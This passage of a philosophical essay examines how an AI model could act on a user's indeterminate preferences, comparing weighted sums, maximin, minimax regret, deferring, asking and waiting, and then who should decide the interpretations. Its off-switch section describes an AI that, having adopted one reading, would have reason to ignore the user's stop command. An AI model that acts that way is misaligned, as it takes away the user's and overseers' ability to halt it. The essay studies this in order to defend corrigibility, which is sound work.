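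We could merge readings that have the same utilities. The Doubter and Procrastinator readings would then count as one, and the home test would win comfortably. But readings that value the benefit at 99 and 101 would still count separately, although they hardly differ.

Armstrong's later method makes the problem worse, as he recognised. With one Doubter-like reading and one Unconcerned reading, it gives a multiplier of 17. Adding the Procrastinator halves the multiplier to 8.5 and adds another set of utilities that favours the scan, so that reading counts twice.

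Replacing the list with a continuous range of readings doesn't help either. Suppose every value of the benefit from 10 to 100 units of dread is admissible, and we spread the weight evenly over these values. The average is 55, so the scan scores 8 and the home test 5.2. Now suppose we fix the benefit at 100 and describe the same readings by how much Ana minds a unit of dread, which ranges from 1 to 10. If we spread the weight evenly over that range, the average is 5.5, so the scan scores 3.5 and the home test 4.3. The readings are the same and the two ways of spreading the weight seem equally fair, but they put different tests first.

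### What the weights could measure

Under ordinary uncertainty, we have a principled way to handle new readings. If we divide the Doubter into three readings, we divide the probability that Ana is the Doubter among them, so the total stays the same. But if Ana's attitude is indeterminate, no reading is the correct one, so we can't weight readings by their probability of being correct. The AI can still reasonably assign a probability to whether a reading is admissible, or to whether her attitude is indeterminate at all, but these probabilities don't provide weights for readings it already knows are admissible.

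The weights might instead measure how well each reading fits Ana. This could be useful for a real person, because a reading that fits slightly worse than its rivals could keep a small weight instead of dropping out suddenly. But we stipulated that Ana's three readings fit equally well, so fit gives no reason to weight one above another. If we therefore weight them equally, we are counting readings again.

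A third possibility comes from the theory of vagueness. In *Quantitative supervaluationism* (2025), Iacona and Iaquinto give each way of making a sentence precise a number, its "proximity", and these numbers add up to 1. A sentence's value is the total proximity of the ways that make it true. If Ana's readings have equal proximity, "Ana values the benefit at 100" has a value of two thirds, and "Ana values the benefit at both 100 and 10" has a value of 0.

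These values follow the rules of probability, but they needn't measure the chance that a sentence is true. Iacona and Iaquinto say they can be interpreted as degrees of truth or as degrees to which it is rational to accept a sentence. Even someone who thinks that vague sentences are neither true nor false can use the second interpretation, so it suits an interpretationist who wants numerical weights but denies that there is a fact about which reading is correct.

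Their theory takes the proximity numbers as given, though. In their examples we have some idea of how the numbers should compare, since it is more reasonable to call a man tall at 1.90 metres than at 1.75. We have no similar guide for Ana's readings. Giving them equal numbers is a special case of the theory, but the theory has no rule for how finely to divide the readings.

Even with degrees of truth, the AI needs a reason to multiply them by utilities. Williams illustrates this with his bower bird, which values an outcome by the number of blue things in it. Suppose we add two things that are each blue to degree 0.6. If we count things by their degree of blueness, they add 1.2 to the value, but if we count only fully blue things, they add nothing. Similarly, a designer could have the AI count Ana's preferences by degree or count only those she fully has. Counting by degree leads to a weighted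 sum, and counting only full preferences leads back to determinate preference.

### Where the comparison with moral uncertainty fails

MacAskill and colleagues allow that there may be no fact about how the values in two moral theories compare, and that their method might then provide a common scale for practical purposes. An AI that combines readings of Ana needs a common scale for the same reason, so the methods for equalising theories suit her case in this respect.

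But someone who is unsure about morality usually thinks that one of the theories may be true, so she can compromise as a hedge. The AI can't defend the home test that way if no reading of Ana is correct. It would need another reason to compromise, such as avoiding options that are very bad on at least one reading.

The case for giving each reading equal influence is also weaker. MacAskill and colleagues consider the objection that we can be unfair to people but not to theories. They reply that equal influence keeps the method neutral between theories and prevents a theory that someone barely believes from dominating her decisions. Ana has no degrees of belief in the readings for the method to protect. The only person the AI could treat unfairly is Ana, who is the same woman on the Unconcerned reading as on every other.

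People can also correct their confidence in a moral theory when they meet a new argument. But if Ana's attitude is indeterminate, nothing she says or does could show that one third was the wrong weight for the Unconcerned reading. An engineer who uses a weighted sum should therefore record the weights and the scale as her own choices, and calculate how far she could change them before the AI would book a different test.

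## Acting cautiously: limiting losses, asking and deferring

A weighted sum requires a weight for each interpretation of Ana's preferences, and nothing about her determines those weights. A cautious AI might try to avoid weights by looking only at how badly each option could turn out. It might also leave the decision to Ana or ask her more questions. Researchers developed these methods for machines that don't yet know what a person wants, so the methods may not work when the person has no definite preference to discover.

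### Two cautious rules

*Maximin* picks the option whose lowest value across the admissible readings is highest. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret across those readings is smallest. An option's regret on a reading is how much less value it has than the best option on that reading.

| Option | Doubter and Procrastinator | Unconcerned | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
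| Scan | 17 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Home test | 10.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 6.4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

Maximin picks doing nothing, the only option that never falls below 0. Minimax regret picks the scan, which could leave Ana at most 1 worse off than the best option would, whereas staying at home could leave her 17 worse off.

Both rules have one clear advantage over a weighted sum because they don't count readings. The last two columns stay the same if we divide the Doubter into three women with the same utilities. They also stay the same if we add readings that value the benefit between 10 and 100, because an option's lowest value and largest regret always occur at one end of the range.

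But both rules depend on how we scale the readings against each other:

| Change to the Unconcerned utilities | Maximin picks | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Scan |
| Multiply by 40 | Nothing | Home test |
| Multiply by 200 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Add 20 | Scan | Scan |

Multiplying by 40 raises the scan's largest regret to 40 and the home test's to 8, while the figure for doing nothing stays at 17, so minimax regret picks the home test. Multiplying by 200 raises the first two figures to 200 and 40, so it picks doing nothing. Adding 20 leaves every regret unchanged, because regret depends only on differences within a reading. But it raises the scan's lowest value to 17, compared with 10.6 for the home test and 0 for doing nothing, so maximin picks the scan. Minimax regret therefore needs a common unit across readings, as a weighted sum does, and maximin needs a common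 zero as well.

Under minimax regret, adding an option can also change the AI's choice even if the AI rejects the new option. Suppose the hospital offers Ana a massage instead of a test, and the massage is worth 7 to her on every reading. Its largest regret is 10, so the AI doesn't choose it. But the best result on the Unconcerned reading is now 7 instead of 0. This raises the scan's largest regret to 8 and the home test's to 7.2, so the AI switches from the scan to the home test.

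Minimax regret doesn't really avoid weights either. If the AI may use lotteries, it can reduce its largest regret on the original numbers to about 0.89 by booking the scan with probability 0.86 and the home test otherwise. That lottery is also among the best choices for an AI that gives the Unconcerned utilities a weight of 8/9 and the others a weight of 1/9. In effect, the utilities determine the weights under minimax regret, and those weights change with the scale.

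### What counts as safe

Most work on cautious machines assumes that a person has a true reward function that the machine doesn't know. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, considered a user who can give only upper and lower limits for each reward. They preferred minimax regret to maximin because maximin chooses a plan for the worst possible rewards, while a plan has regret only if another plan would have done better. Minimax regret also guarantees that the chosen plan falls short of the best plan by no more than its largest regret, whatever the true rewards are.

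Their program used regret to decide what to ask. It asked whether a particular reward was above some number, concentrating on rewards that affected its current plan or the strongest rival plan. In 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, it reached zero regret after fewer than 100 questions on average, having removed only about a third of the original uncertainty. This is encouraging for an AI that is merely ignorant, because it can stop asking long before it knows everything. It wouldn't need to know whether Ana values the benefit at 40 or at 100, since the scan is best whenever the value is above 20.

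In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) applied caution to goals that an engineer has written down. In their example, an engineer writes rewards for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, but forgets that it may also meet lava. Rewards that punished lava would have produced the same behaviour in her lava-free tests, so the robot treats them as just as likely to be what she meant as the rewards she wrote. It then draws a sample of possible rewards and plans for the worst of them. In simulations this made the robot much better at avoiding lava, though the researchers concede that it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

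Their appendix describes the problem maximin has in Ana's case. They write that "rewards need a reference point" because worst-case planning depends on where we put the zero. If we give one action a value of 0 under every possible reward function, the robot will choose it unless another action is better under all of them. They tried measuring rewards relative to the robot's starting state, its average behaviour in training, and the general level of reward available. Training behaviour worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test worlds.

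We can do the same with Ana's options. If we measure every option from doing nothing, maximin picks doing nothing. It picks the scan if we measure from the scan, and the home test if we measure from the home test. The baseline wins each time because no option beats another on every reading. The AI no longer needs a common scale, but its choice now depends on which baseline someone chose.

Two proposals from 2020 use other baselines. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli penalised a machine for any action that changed how well it could pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. These didn't have to be goals that people care about. In small simulated worlds, randomly generated goals were enough to prevent damage. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen and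 Marcus Hutter described an idealised agent that plans for the worst among the likelier models of its world and can hand control to a human mentor. They proved, under assumptions about those models, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause a kind of event that has never happened before. They also proved that it will eventually do at least as well as the mentor.

Both ideas would make Ana's AI more careful with drastic treatments than with appointments she can cancel, which seems right however we interpret her preferences. But they don't settle whether to book the scan. The AI will learn to decline scans if Ana is the mentor, but it may learn to book them if the mentor is her doctor.

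### The off-switch argument

The AI could let Ana decide instead of choosing a baseline itself. The best-known argument for this comes from *assistance games*, in which a person and a machine have the same utility function but only the person knows what it is. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person stop it.

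Suppose an AI is uncertain only because it lacks information. It assigns equal probability to the scan being worth 17 or −1 to a patient, who will allow the scan only if it is good for her. Booking at once has an expected value of 8, and switching itself off has a value of 0. Letting her decide has an expected value of 8.5, because her refusal would replace the loss of 1 with 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if, given what the AI knows, its action could be either good or bad for that person. An AI designed to help therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working.

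This reason disappears if the machine is sure what the person wants and thinks she may choose badly. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. To test the role of uncertainty, Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with an AI that learned a person's utilities from 30 error-prone choices. An AI that kept only its best estimate never deferred, even though that estimate could be wrong, while versions that represented their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues also showed that if deferring carries any penalty, an AI without uncertainty won't defer even to a perfectly rational person.

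### Deferring to Ana

The argument requires the person's decision to depend on how good the action is for her. All three readings predict that Ana will decline the scan, so her decision doesn't depend on its value to her. If an AI thought the scan was equally likely to be worth 17 or −1 to her, booking it would have an expected value of 8, and letting her decide would have a value of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that when a person's response is unrelated to her utility, the machine can always do at least as well by deciding for itself.

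Deferring to a person can resolve an AI's ignorance about what she wants, but not indeterminacy in her preferences. Admissible interpretations all fit everything she would do, including how she would respond if the AI asked her to decide. Deferring to her therefore leads to the same outcome on every interpretation. If no option is best on all of them, that outcome isn't either.

An engineer who assumes that people's errors are random could easily miss this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who sometimes chooses wrongly, but less often when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, a woman for whom the scan is worth 17 would refuse it about 3 per cent of the time, and a woman for whom it is worth −1 about 55 per cent. If an AI starts with even odds and sees Ana refuse once, it will put the probability that the scan is worth 17 to her at about 6 per cent. After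 a few more refusals it will be almost certain that she is the Unconcerned woman. But the Doubter would have refused every time too, because her error is systematic, so the refusals don't help distinguish the two women, and the AI is almost certain only because it assumes that errors are random.

Under the Unconcerned reading, the AI can do no better than defer, but under the other two readings, Ana's refusal is a mistake that leaves her 17 worse off.

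Deferring to a person is still permissible if, on at least one admissible interpretation, she knows the relevant facts and chooses well by her own standards, because deferring is best on that interpretation. Benavoli and colleagues prove a similar result, that no alternative dominates deferring to a rational person with several competing utility functions. Deferring can stop being permissible when the AI knows something that the person doesn't know on any interpretation, such as that her train is cancelled.

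Indeterminacy also makes the off-switch argument a weaker basis for safety. Suppose the AI has adopted the Doubter reading for practical purposes, and Ana tells it to stop as it is about to book the scan. On that reading, she is making a mistake that will leave her worse off by 17, so the AI has a reason to ignore her. It would be unwise to let the off switch depend on which reading the AI has adopted. Benavoli and colleagues suggest ranking obedience to a shutdown command above every other task, so that no amount of success elsewhere can make up for disobeying. A fixed bonus for obedience wouldn't be enough, because enough other tasks could outweigh it. Under their rule, Ana could stop the AI whichever reading it had adopted, though the AI would still have to decide what to propose.

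### When to ask

According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent should ask a question only if the expected value of the information outweighs the burden of the interaction. The best question is the one whose answer would most help the agent decide, which may not be about what it is least sure of. Under a separate rule in the survey, the agent should hand over a decision when its own expected loss is greater than the other decision-maker's expected loss plus the burden of consulting them.

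Asking can't reveal the right reading if Ana's attitude is indeterminate, but the AI can't be certain that it is. Suppose the AI will leave her alone unless it learns more, and it gives a 20 per cent chance that her attitude is merely underdetermined and that a question would reveal it. In that case, there is a 50 per cent chance that her answer will show the scan is worth 17 units to her, an average gain of 8.5. The question is therefore worth 0.2 × 8.5, or 1.7 units, and the AI should ask it if that is more than the bother to Ana. Each question that fails to separate the readings should lower the AI's estimate of the chance that another will succeed. If each question bothers her by 0.5 units, the AI should stop asking once that chance drops below about 6 per cent.

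A question may also give Ana a preference she didn't have before. This isn't obviously bad. If there was no fact about what she wanted, the new preference doesn't override an old one, and it seems better for Ana to decide than for the AI to choose at random. But the wording may influence which preference she forms, so whoever writes the question has some control over the answer.

Training can make AI agents better at asking for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes agents that wrote database queries or software from instructions with gaps, and could ask a human for help. Rewarding an agent for finding the gaps and avoiding needless questions made it better at both on tasks it hadn't seen. Standard training doesn't penalise an agent that confidently solves the wrong problem. However, these gaps had answers that a human could supply, so the result concerns missing information,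 not indeterminacy.

### Noticing that there is no answer

An AI must notice a tie to respond well to it. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested four models released in 2025. They gave each model a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person preferred. Suppose a woman ranks pizza first, then sushi, tacos and soup. She should prefer pizza and tacos to sushi and soup, because she prefers pizza to sushi and tacos to soup. But whether she prefers pizza and soup to sushi and tacos can't be inferred from her ranking.

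When the ranking settled the question, the models answered correctly in 85 to 100 per cent of cases. When it didn't, they recognised this in only 0 to 20 per cent. They nearly always picked the bundle that contained the person's favourite item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle held 20, and they rarely mentioned that they were assuming the person would prefer it. Letting them write code didn't help with these questions, because they built the same assumption into their programs.

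Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped in another task, where the models had to work out from a list of comparisons whether someone preferred one item to another. All four models then recognised every pair for which the list gave no answer. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began to choose this option for pairs where the list did give an answer, and its accuracy on one difficult set of these fell from 100 to 33 per cent. Telling an AI that it may report a tie could therefore make it report ties that don't exist.

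Hosseini and colleagues use "indeterminacy" for missing information and for problems that have no solution, not for rival interpretations of a person. The woman who ranked the food may well have a definite preference between the bundles, which she could report if asked. Ana's case is probably harder to recognise, because nothing appears to be missing and her steady refusals look like an ordinary preference. Newer models may do better than these four, but an ensemble of the kind Wang suggests, with one member for each interpretation, would detect ties between interpretations more reliably.

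### Waiting and doing nothing

Cautious designs often treat inaction as safe. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) describes a "safe" action as one whose utility is guaranteed in every state of the world that fits the agent's observations. It also lets designers assign a negative utility to refusing to act. These definitions assume that we know the utility function and are unsure only about the world. Doing nothing guarantees Ana a utility of 0 on every reading, but only because we chose to set it at 0. On the Doubter reading, doing nothing gives her 17 less utility than the scan would.

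It may not even be clear what counts as doing nothing. Suppose the hospital now books a scan for every patient who doesn't object. Ana will have the scan if her AI does nothing, so an AI that uses inaction as its baseline will leave the booking in place. The hospital has changed the AI's choice by changing a form, although Ana's attitudes and the scan itself are the same as before.

Waiting is often better than acting or refusing. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) shows mathematically that an agent often does best to delay when it can't at first tell which of two rewards is better and loses little by waiting. Delay helps because the agent can observe more, but further observations wouldn't separate the readings of Ana if they really tie. Still, the AI may be wrong about the tie, and Ana's attitude may change. If the hospital allows free cancellation, the AI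 could hold an appointment for her, tell her about it, and let her cancel. She would lose almost nothing on any reading, whereas losing the appointment could leave her 17 worse off on two of them.

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about robots: a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if the robot can reverse it, but not if it can't. Minimax regret doesn't account for this difference unless we include waiting as an option. In the earlier example, a man's risky treatment is worth 150 years to him on one interpretation and 30 on the other, while refusing it is worth 60. The largest regret is 90 for refusing and 30 for taking the treatment, so minimax regret, though meant to limit losses, favors a treatment with a one-in-two chance of killing him immediately. If the treatment will still be available next year, the AI should wait, because waiting loses him very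 little on either interpretation.

Maximin has the opposite fault. If we measure from doing nothing, it lets the AI book a test only if the test is good for Ana on every reading. On the readings so far, the benefit is worth at least 10, so these are exactly the tests she would accept anyway, and the AI adds nothing to her own judgement. Adding more readings can only reduce what the AI is willing to do. Suppose we add an Optimist reading, on which she values the benefit at 8 and thinks tests are 1.25 times as likely to help as they really are. It predicts the same choices, since 8 times 1.25 is 10. If the doctor offers a test with a 0.2 chance of helping and a dread of 1.8, Ana would accept it. But the AI won't book it, because on the Optimist reading it is worth −0.2 to her.

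Minimax regret would book that test, because declining it could leave Ana 18.2 worse off. But a wide set of readings can make this rule reckless. If we include the extreme Doubter, it will book the same frightening and nearly useless test that a weighted sum would. Neither minimax regret nor maximin can make up for a badly chosen set of readings. Before using maximin, an engineer has to exclude the reversed readings in particular, since under them nearly everything that helps Ana counts as a harm.

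## Who may decide which interpretations count

Someone has to choose the set of readings, and it is usually the company that builds the AI. Later steps also require decisions that the facts about Ana don't settle. The table shows how each decision can change the choice among the gentler scan, the home test and doing nothing.

| What the developer decides | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
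| Which behaviour is evidence | Only her choices, which the AI follows: nothing | Her feelings too, and her relief at being well is strong enough to suggest a benefit worth 100: scan |
| Which constraints hold | Her beliefs must fit the evidence, and neglecting the future counts as a desire: nothing | No sensible woman cares so little about her health: scan |
| How to weight and scale the readings | Equal weights, with dread as the common unit: scan | Equal weights, with the Unconcerned utilities multiplied by 40: home test |
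| How to break ties | Choose the option with the highest minimum value: nothing | Choose the option with the smallest maximum regret: scan |

A developer who wanted a particular result for Ana could reach it by a route that many reasonable people would defend.

This discretion is a form of power, even if the developer means well. Ana can ask a company to correct a factual mistake about her, but if there is no fact about which interpretation is right, she can't show that the company made a mistake. Williams claims that Alpha's arbitrary choice is immune from neutral criticism, and the same immunity protects the company. The choice can also benefit whoever makes it, as when a hospital that earns a fee for each scan treats every patient as a Doubter. And a developer's rule can reach every user on the same day, while a doctor who treats every refusal as a lapse affects only her own patients.

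Even a moral nihilist, who can't complain that the company built in the wrong values, can object that it is acting on its own preferences and calling them Ana's.

### Discretion in training data

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured a related kind of discretion in the data that developers use to train language models. They compare annotators, who pick the better or safer of two answers, to judges, who must apply broad principles to cases nobody foresaw. But legal precedents develop slowly, one case at a time, which gives courts a chance to correct them, while a model can repeat an annotator's judgement across millions of conversations as soon as it is released.

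The researchers took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had the language model GPT-4o judge which of two answers each principle favoured. If the principles agree, the annotator has nothing left to decide. If they conflict, she has to decide which matters more, and if none favours either answer, she can choose as she likes. In two public datasets, the principles conflicted for 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs of answers.

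Annotators also went against the principles when the principles agreed with each other, in 28.9 per cent of such cases in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic and 14.4 per cent in one from Peking University. Models did not reliably learn the annotators' priorities. Reward models, which score answers during training, ranked the principles much as the annotators did. But after training with such a reward model, one version of Meta's Llama 3 still ordered 71 per cent of the pairs of principles differently from Anthropic's annotators, about the same share as before the training.

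Buyl and colleagues call choices against an agreed verdict "arbitrary", which seems too strong. The researchers borrowed the 21 principles from another project, so the annotators may have followed different ones or understood the same ones differently from GPT-4o. GPT-4o almost never went against the consensus, but as the researchers point out, it had also judged what each principle favoured. Their measure of other people's discretion therefore depended on their own choice of principles and judge.

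### Clicks or answers

Social media companies have to decide which behaviour shows what people want to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared two answers. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the person was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering over them. The users then looked at all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

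The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the latest tweets, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| How readers felt about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Whether users wanted such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Whether users wanted such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

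Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but liked its political choices less than the ones they would have seen without it.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the user wanted more like it, and kept the ten highest. This feed was less angry and less hostile than the algorithm's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own. With only three possible scores for about twenty tweets, ties were inevitable, and the researchers broke them at random. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead, the feed contained much less hostile content and no longer showed people more of their own side, though few users would ever hear about the tie-breaking rule.

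Suppose a woman clicks on angry tweets but says she doesn't want them. She may have a weakness she would like to be rid of, in which case her clicks are mistakes, or she may enjoy a quarrel and not want to admit it, in which case her answers are misleading. Milli and colleagues note that economists have usually trusted choices over statements, partly because people may tell a researcher what they think the researcher wants to hear. The audit is good evidence that clicks and answers differ, but it doesn't show which of them reveals what people want. For many users, further evidence probably would, such as whether they keep using a filter that hides angry tweets, so their preferences are underdetermined by the current evidence rather than indeterminate.

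The company has to rank tweets before anyone collects that evidence, and it has a reason to favour clicks. Twitter found in its own experiments that the algorithm kept people on the site for longer, and advertisers pay for their attention. The conflict of interest may be smaller than it looks, since some platforms report that using survey answers helps them keep users. The audit was also limited because it covered a single period and its volunteers were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

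Even a company that relies entirely on behaviour has to decide which behaviour counts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024. They compared each person's stated values with the values expressed in posts. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts the person followed, but −0.15 for the values the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was worse for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04, and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

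The posts people liked and reposted fitted their professed values fairly well. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats went slightly against those values. Yet code that X published in 2023 gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to and then get more of them, which would mean the algorithm counts objections as interest. They haven't tested this causally, and replies made up only about 7 per cent of the engagement they recorded.

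### Patients who can't speak for themselves

Medicine has long appointed one person to interpret another's wishes. When a patient can no longer decide, a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to decide as the patient would have. Most people leave no written instructions, and existing instructions often fail to cover the situation, according to the review *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), which combined 16 studies, found that surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68 per cent of the time.

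Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a statistical alternative in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about hypothetical illnesses and use characteristics such as age, religion and education to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. Critics objected that this would treat her as a member of a group and ignore her own values. In response, Brian Earp and others proposed in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* to train a language model further on the patient's own writing and records, so that its predictions would be specific to her.

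Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They report that another group's prototype, which two of the critics had helped to build using somewhat different methods, was right up to 70.6 per cent of the time, making it about as accurate as relatives or slightly more so.

Researchers can test such a tool on healthy people by comparing its predictions with their answers about imagined illnesses. They can't confirm a prediction for the patient who needs it, because she can't answer now, she may die, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues treat this as unavoidable uncertainty about what she wanted, and say we should compare the predictor with relatives, who face the same difficulty. That comparison is fair if she had a preference. But a woman who had never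 thought about living on a ventilator may have had none, or an indeterminate one, and the predictor would still produce an answer.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the personalised predictor doesn't help, whether or not the patient's messages and records contain relevant statements. If they do, her family and doctors would do better to read those statements, with their dates and context. If they don't, the model relies on patterns from the general population, but its prediction still appears to reflect her own views. Marchegiani would build a search tool that finds the patient's own statements, quotes them exactly and sorts them into those for and against the treatment. Her family would then decide with the doctors.

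This dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which a patient's records contain many weak clues that no reader would notice individually but a model might combine. Still, the search tool has an important advantage, because the family can see what the interpretation is based on and disagree with it. But someone still has to judge which statements are relevant and which side each supports.

Suppose Ana is unconscious. A predictor trained on her past would correctly forecast that she would decline the scan, but her doctors couldn't learn from this whether she distrusted tests or didn't care about the benefit. The search tool would find her remark "It wouldn't do much for me" and count it as evidence against the scan, although on the Doubter reading the remark is just a mistaken forecast. Her doctors could still decide as she would have decided, but they would be deferring to her rather than finding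 out what she wanted.

Earp and colleagues are sympathetic to the suggestion that the predictor could draft the patient's written instructions while she is well, for her to correct and approve. Her approval has an authority that no prediction has, however accurate.

### Whose decision is it?

Ana has the best claim to decide how an AI should interpret her. She could say, "Treat me as someone who doesn't care much about tests," just as she might appoint a relative to speak for her. If the readings tie, her instruction can settle what the AI should do, even though it doesn't report a fact about what she wanted before. The AI has to interpret this instruction too, so it may be better to ask her about a procedure, such as whose estimate to use when she and the AI disagree about a test's chance of helping. She can answer that without knowing why she turns tests down. Someone still has to write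 the question, though, and choose what happens if she doesn't answer. Ana's authority over her own case also doesn't extend to rules that apply to other patients.

One standard for shared rules is whether people with different outlooks could accept them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel argued that we should look for fair principles of this kind for AI rather than the true moral theory. He and Geoff Keeling develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They think AI systems must be justifiable to the people they affect, and that the right principles are those that fair processes produce. A nihilist could support this approach as a bargain without believing the principles are true.

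A rule that the AI should use the best available estimates of a test's chances would probably meet this standard, but a rule that every woman must value her health at 100 would not, because many people reject that ideal. The standard counts against one way of excluding the Unconcerned reading, but it doesn't break the tie. It is also hard to apply when people's claims compete. Suppose the last appointment could go to Ana or to a patient who would gain 8 from it. Ana has the stronger claim on the Doubter reading, where she gains 17, and no claim on the Unconcerned reading, where she loses 1, so we would have to interpret her before we could treat her claim fairly.

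In his account of freedom, *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices as they please, even if they never do. A hospital that can change how its AI interprets Ana whenever it likes would dominate her, so she could object even if it always chose a reading that suited her. To avoid dominating her, the hospital would need stable rules, and Ana would need an independent person to appeal to and a realistic chance of using another assistant. Pettit's account is a detailed guide to these checks, but it doesn't identify which reading the AI should use.

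Voters could choose the shared rules instead. A vote can authorise a rule whatever the voters' reasons, as Mongin's example of strategic voting illustrates, so it can work even if we can't tell what voters want any better than we can tell what Ana wants. The greater danger is that a majority who care a lot about health could vote to treat every refusal as a lapse. Voting is better suited to matters such as whether a hospital that earns a fee for each scan may choose the AI's default.

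Experts can settle questions whose answers exist but are unknown. A radiologist can estimate that the scan has a 0.2 chance of helping, and a psychologist may know whether people who book tests and cancel them usually regret cancelling. But neither can tell which reading of Ana is correct if no reading is. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund warned against inferring that someone should be in charge because she knows more. When readings tie, the expert doesn't even know more than anyone else about which one is correct.

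These accounts suit different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Experts should supply the estimates, the public should have a say in the constraints that apply to everyone, and Ana should settle the ties that mainly concern her. The developer will still have to make some choices, and Pettit's checks are most needed for those.

### Vagueness and the right to object

A developer's view of indeterminacy may affect whom she listens to. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, connect three theories of vagueness with three kinds of feedback on an AI system:

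| Theory | Feedback it favours | What this could mean for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| There is a sharp boundary, even if we don't know it | Observing people to learn their preferences | The AI keeps looking for the right reading |
| The world provides no single correct way to draw the boundary | Letting people reject a system | She can refuse to let an AI interpret her |
| The boundary depends on what a community agrees to mean | Checking that outcomes are fair between groups | An auditor checks whether the AI overrides some groups more often than others |

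The pairings are looser than the table suggests. Williamson holds that the boundaries are sharp but unknowable, so a developer who accepts his theory has little reason to keep collecting data. Someone who thinks meaning depends on agreement could just as well want people to be free to reject the system.

Dobbe and colleagues think each kind of feedback is incomplete and would add dissent, meaning deliberate feedback that challenges how the designers specified the system and is unlike any it has received before. An AI might use Ana's history to predict whether she will accept a test, but it might have no way to deal with the objection "I don't accept your list of reasons." Dobbe and colleagues also extend Chang's idea of parity from one person's hard choices to those of groups. Members of a group have different interests and unequal power, so a developer who settles the group's hard choice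 alone is making a political decision.

An earlier paper with the same main title, by Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), describes a dispute of this kind. The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face recognition service to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs and reported several false matches, 40 per cent of them people of colour. Amazon replied that the testers had set a lower confidence threshold than it recommended for such a serious use. Part of the dispute was about who should be responsible for that setting. Amazon recommended a value and its customers could change it, but the people whose faces were compared had no say in it.

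### What developers publish

The largest AI companies now publish some of their rules for interpreting users. In its Model Spec, first released in 2024 and revised several times since, OpenAI ranks its own instructions above those of businesses that use its models, and theirs above those of users. It tells the model to consider the intention behind a request as well as the wording, and to weigh how bad a wrong guess would be when deciding whether to ask. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what a person wants, considering their immediate request, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing, without assuming too much about what they "really" want. Anthropic also says it doesn't want Claude to serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests,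 which many people criticize ranking by clicks for doing.

Under Anthropic's rules, Claude would probably tell Ana how likely the scan is to help, explain why it might be worth having, and respect her refusal. This is sensible, and it works because Ana makes the decision, so Claude doesn't need to choose an interpretation. The rules help less if she is unconscious, or if Claude has to decide how hard to press her. Both companies mostly treat ambiguity as missing information that a question or a careful guess can supply.

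A company can also publish its principles without publishing how it weighs them. Buyl and colleagues cite Anthropic's explanation of an earlier constitution, which says that the model applied one principle at a time when it criticised and compared answers in training. The model applied every principle many times, but this did not settle which should take priority when two conflicted.

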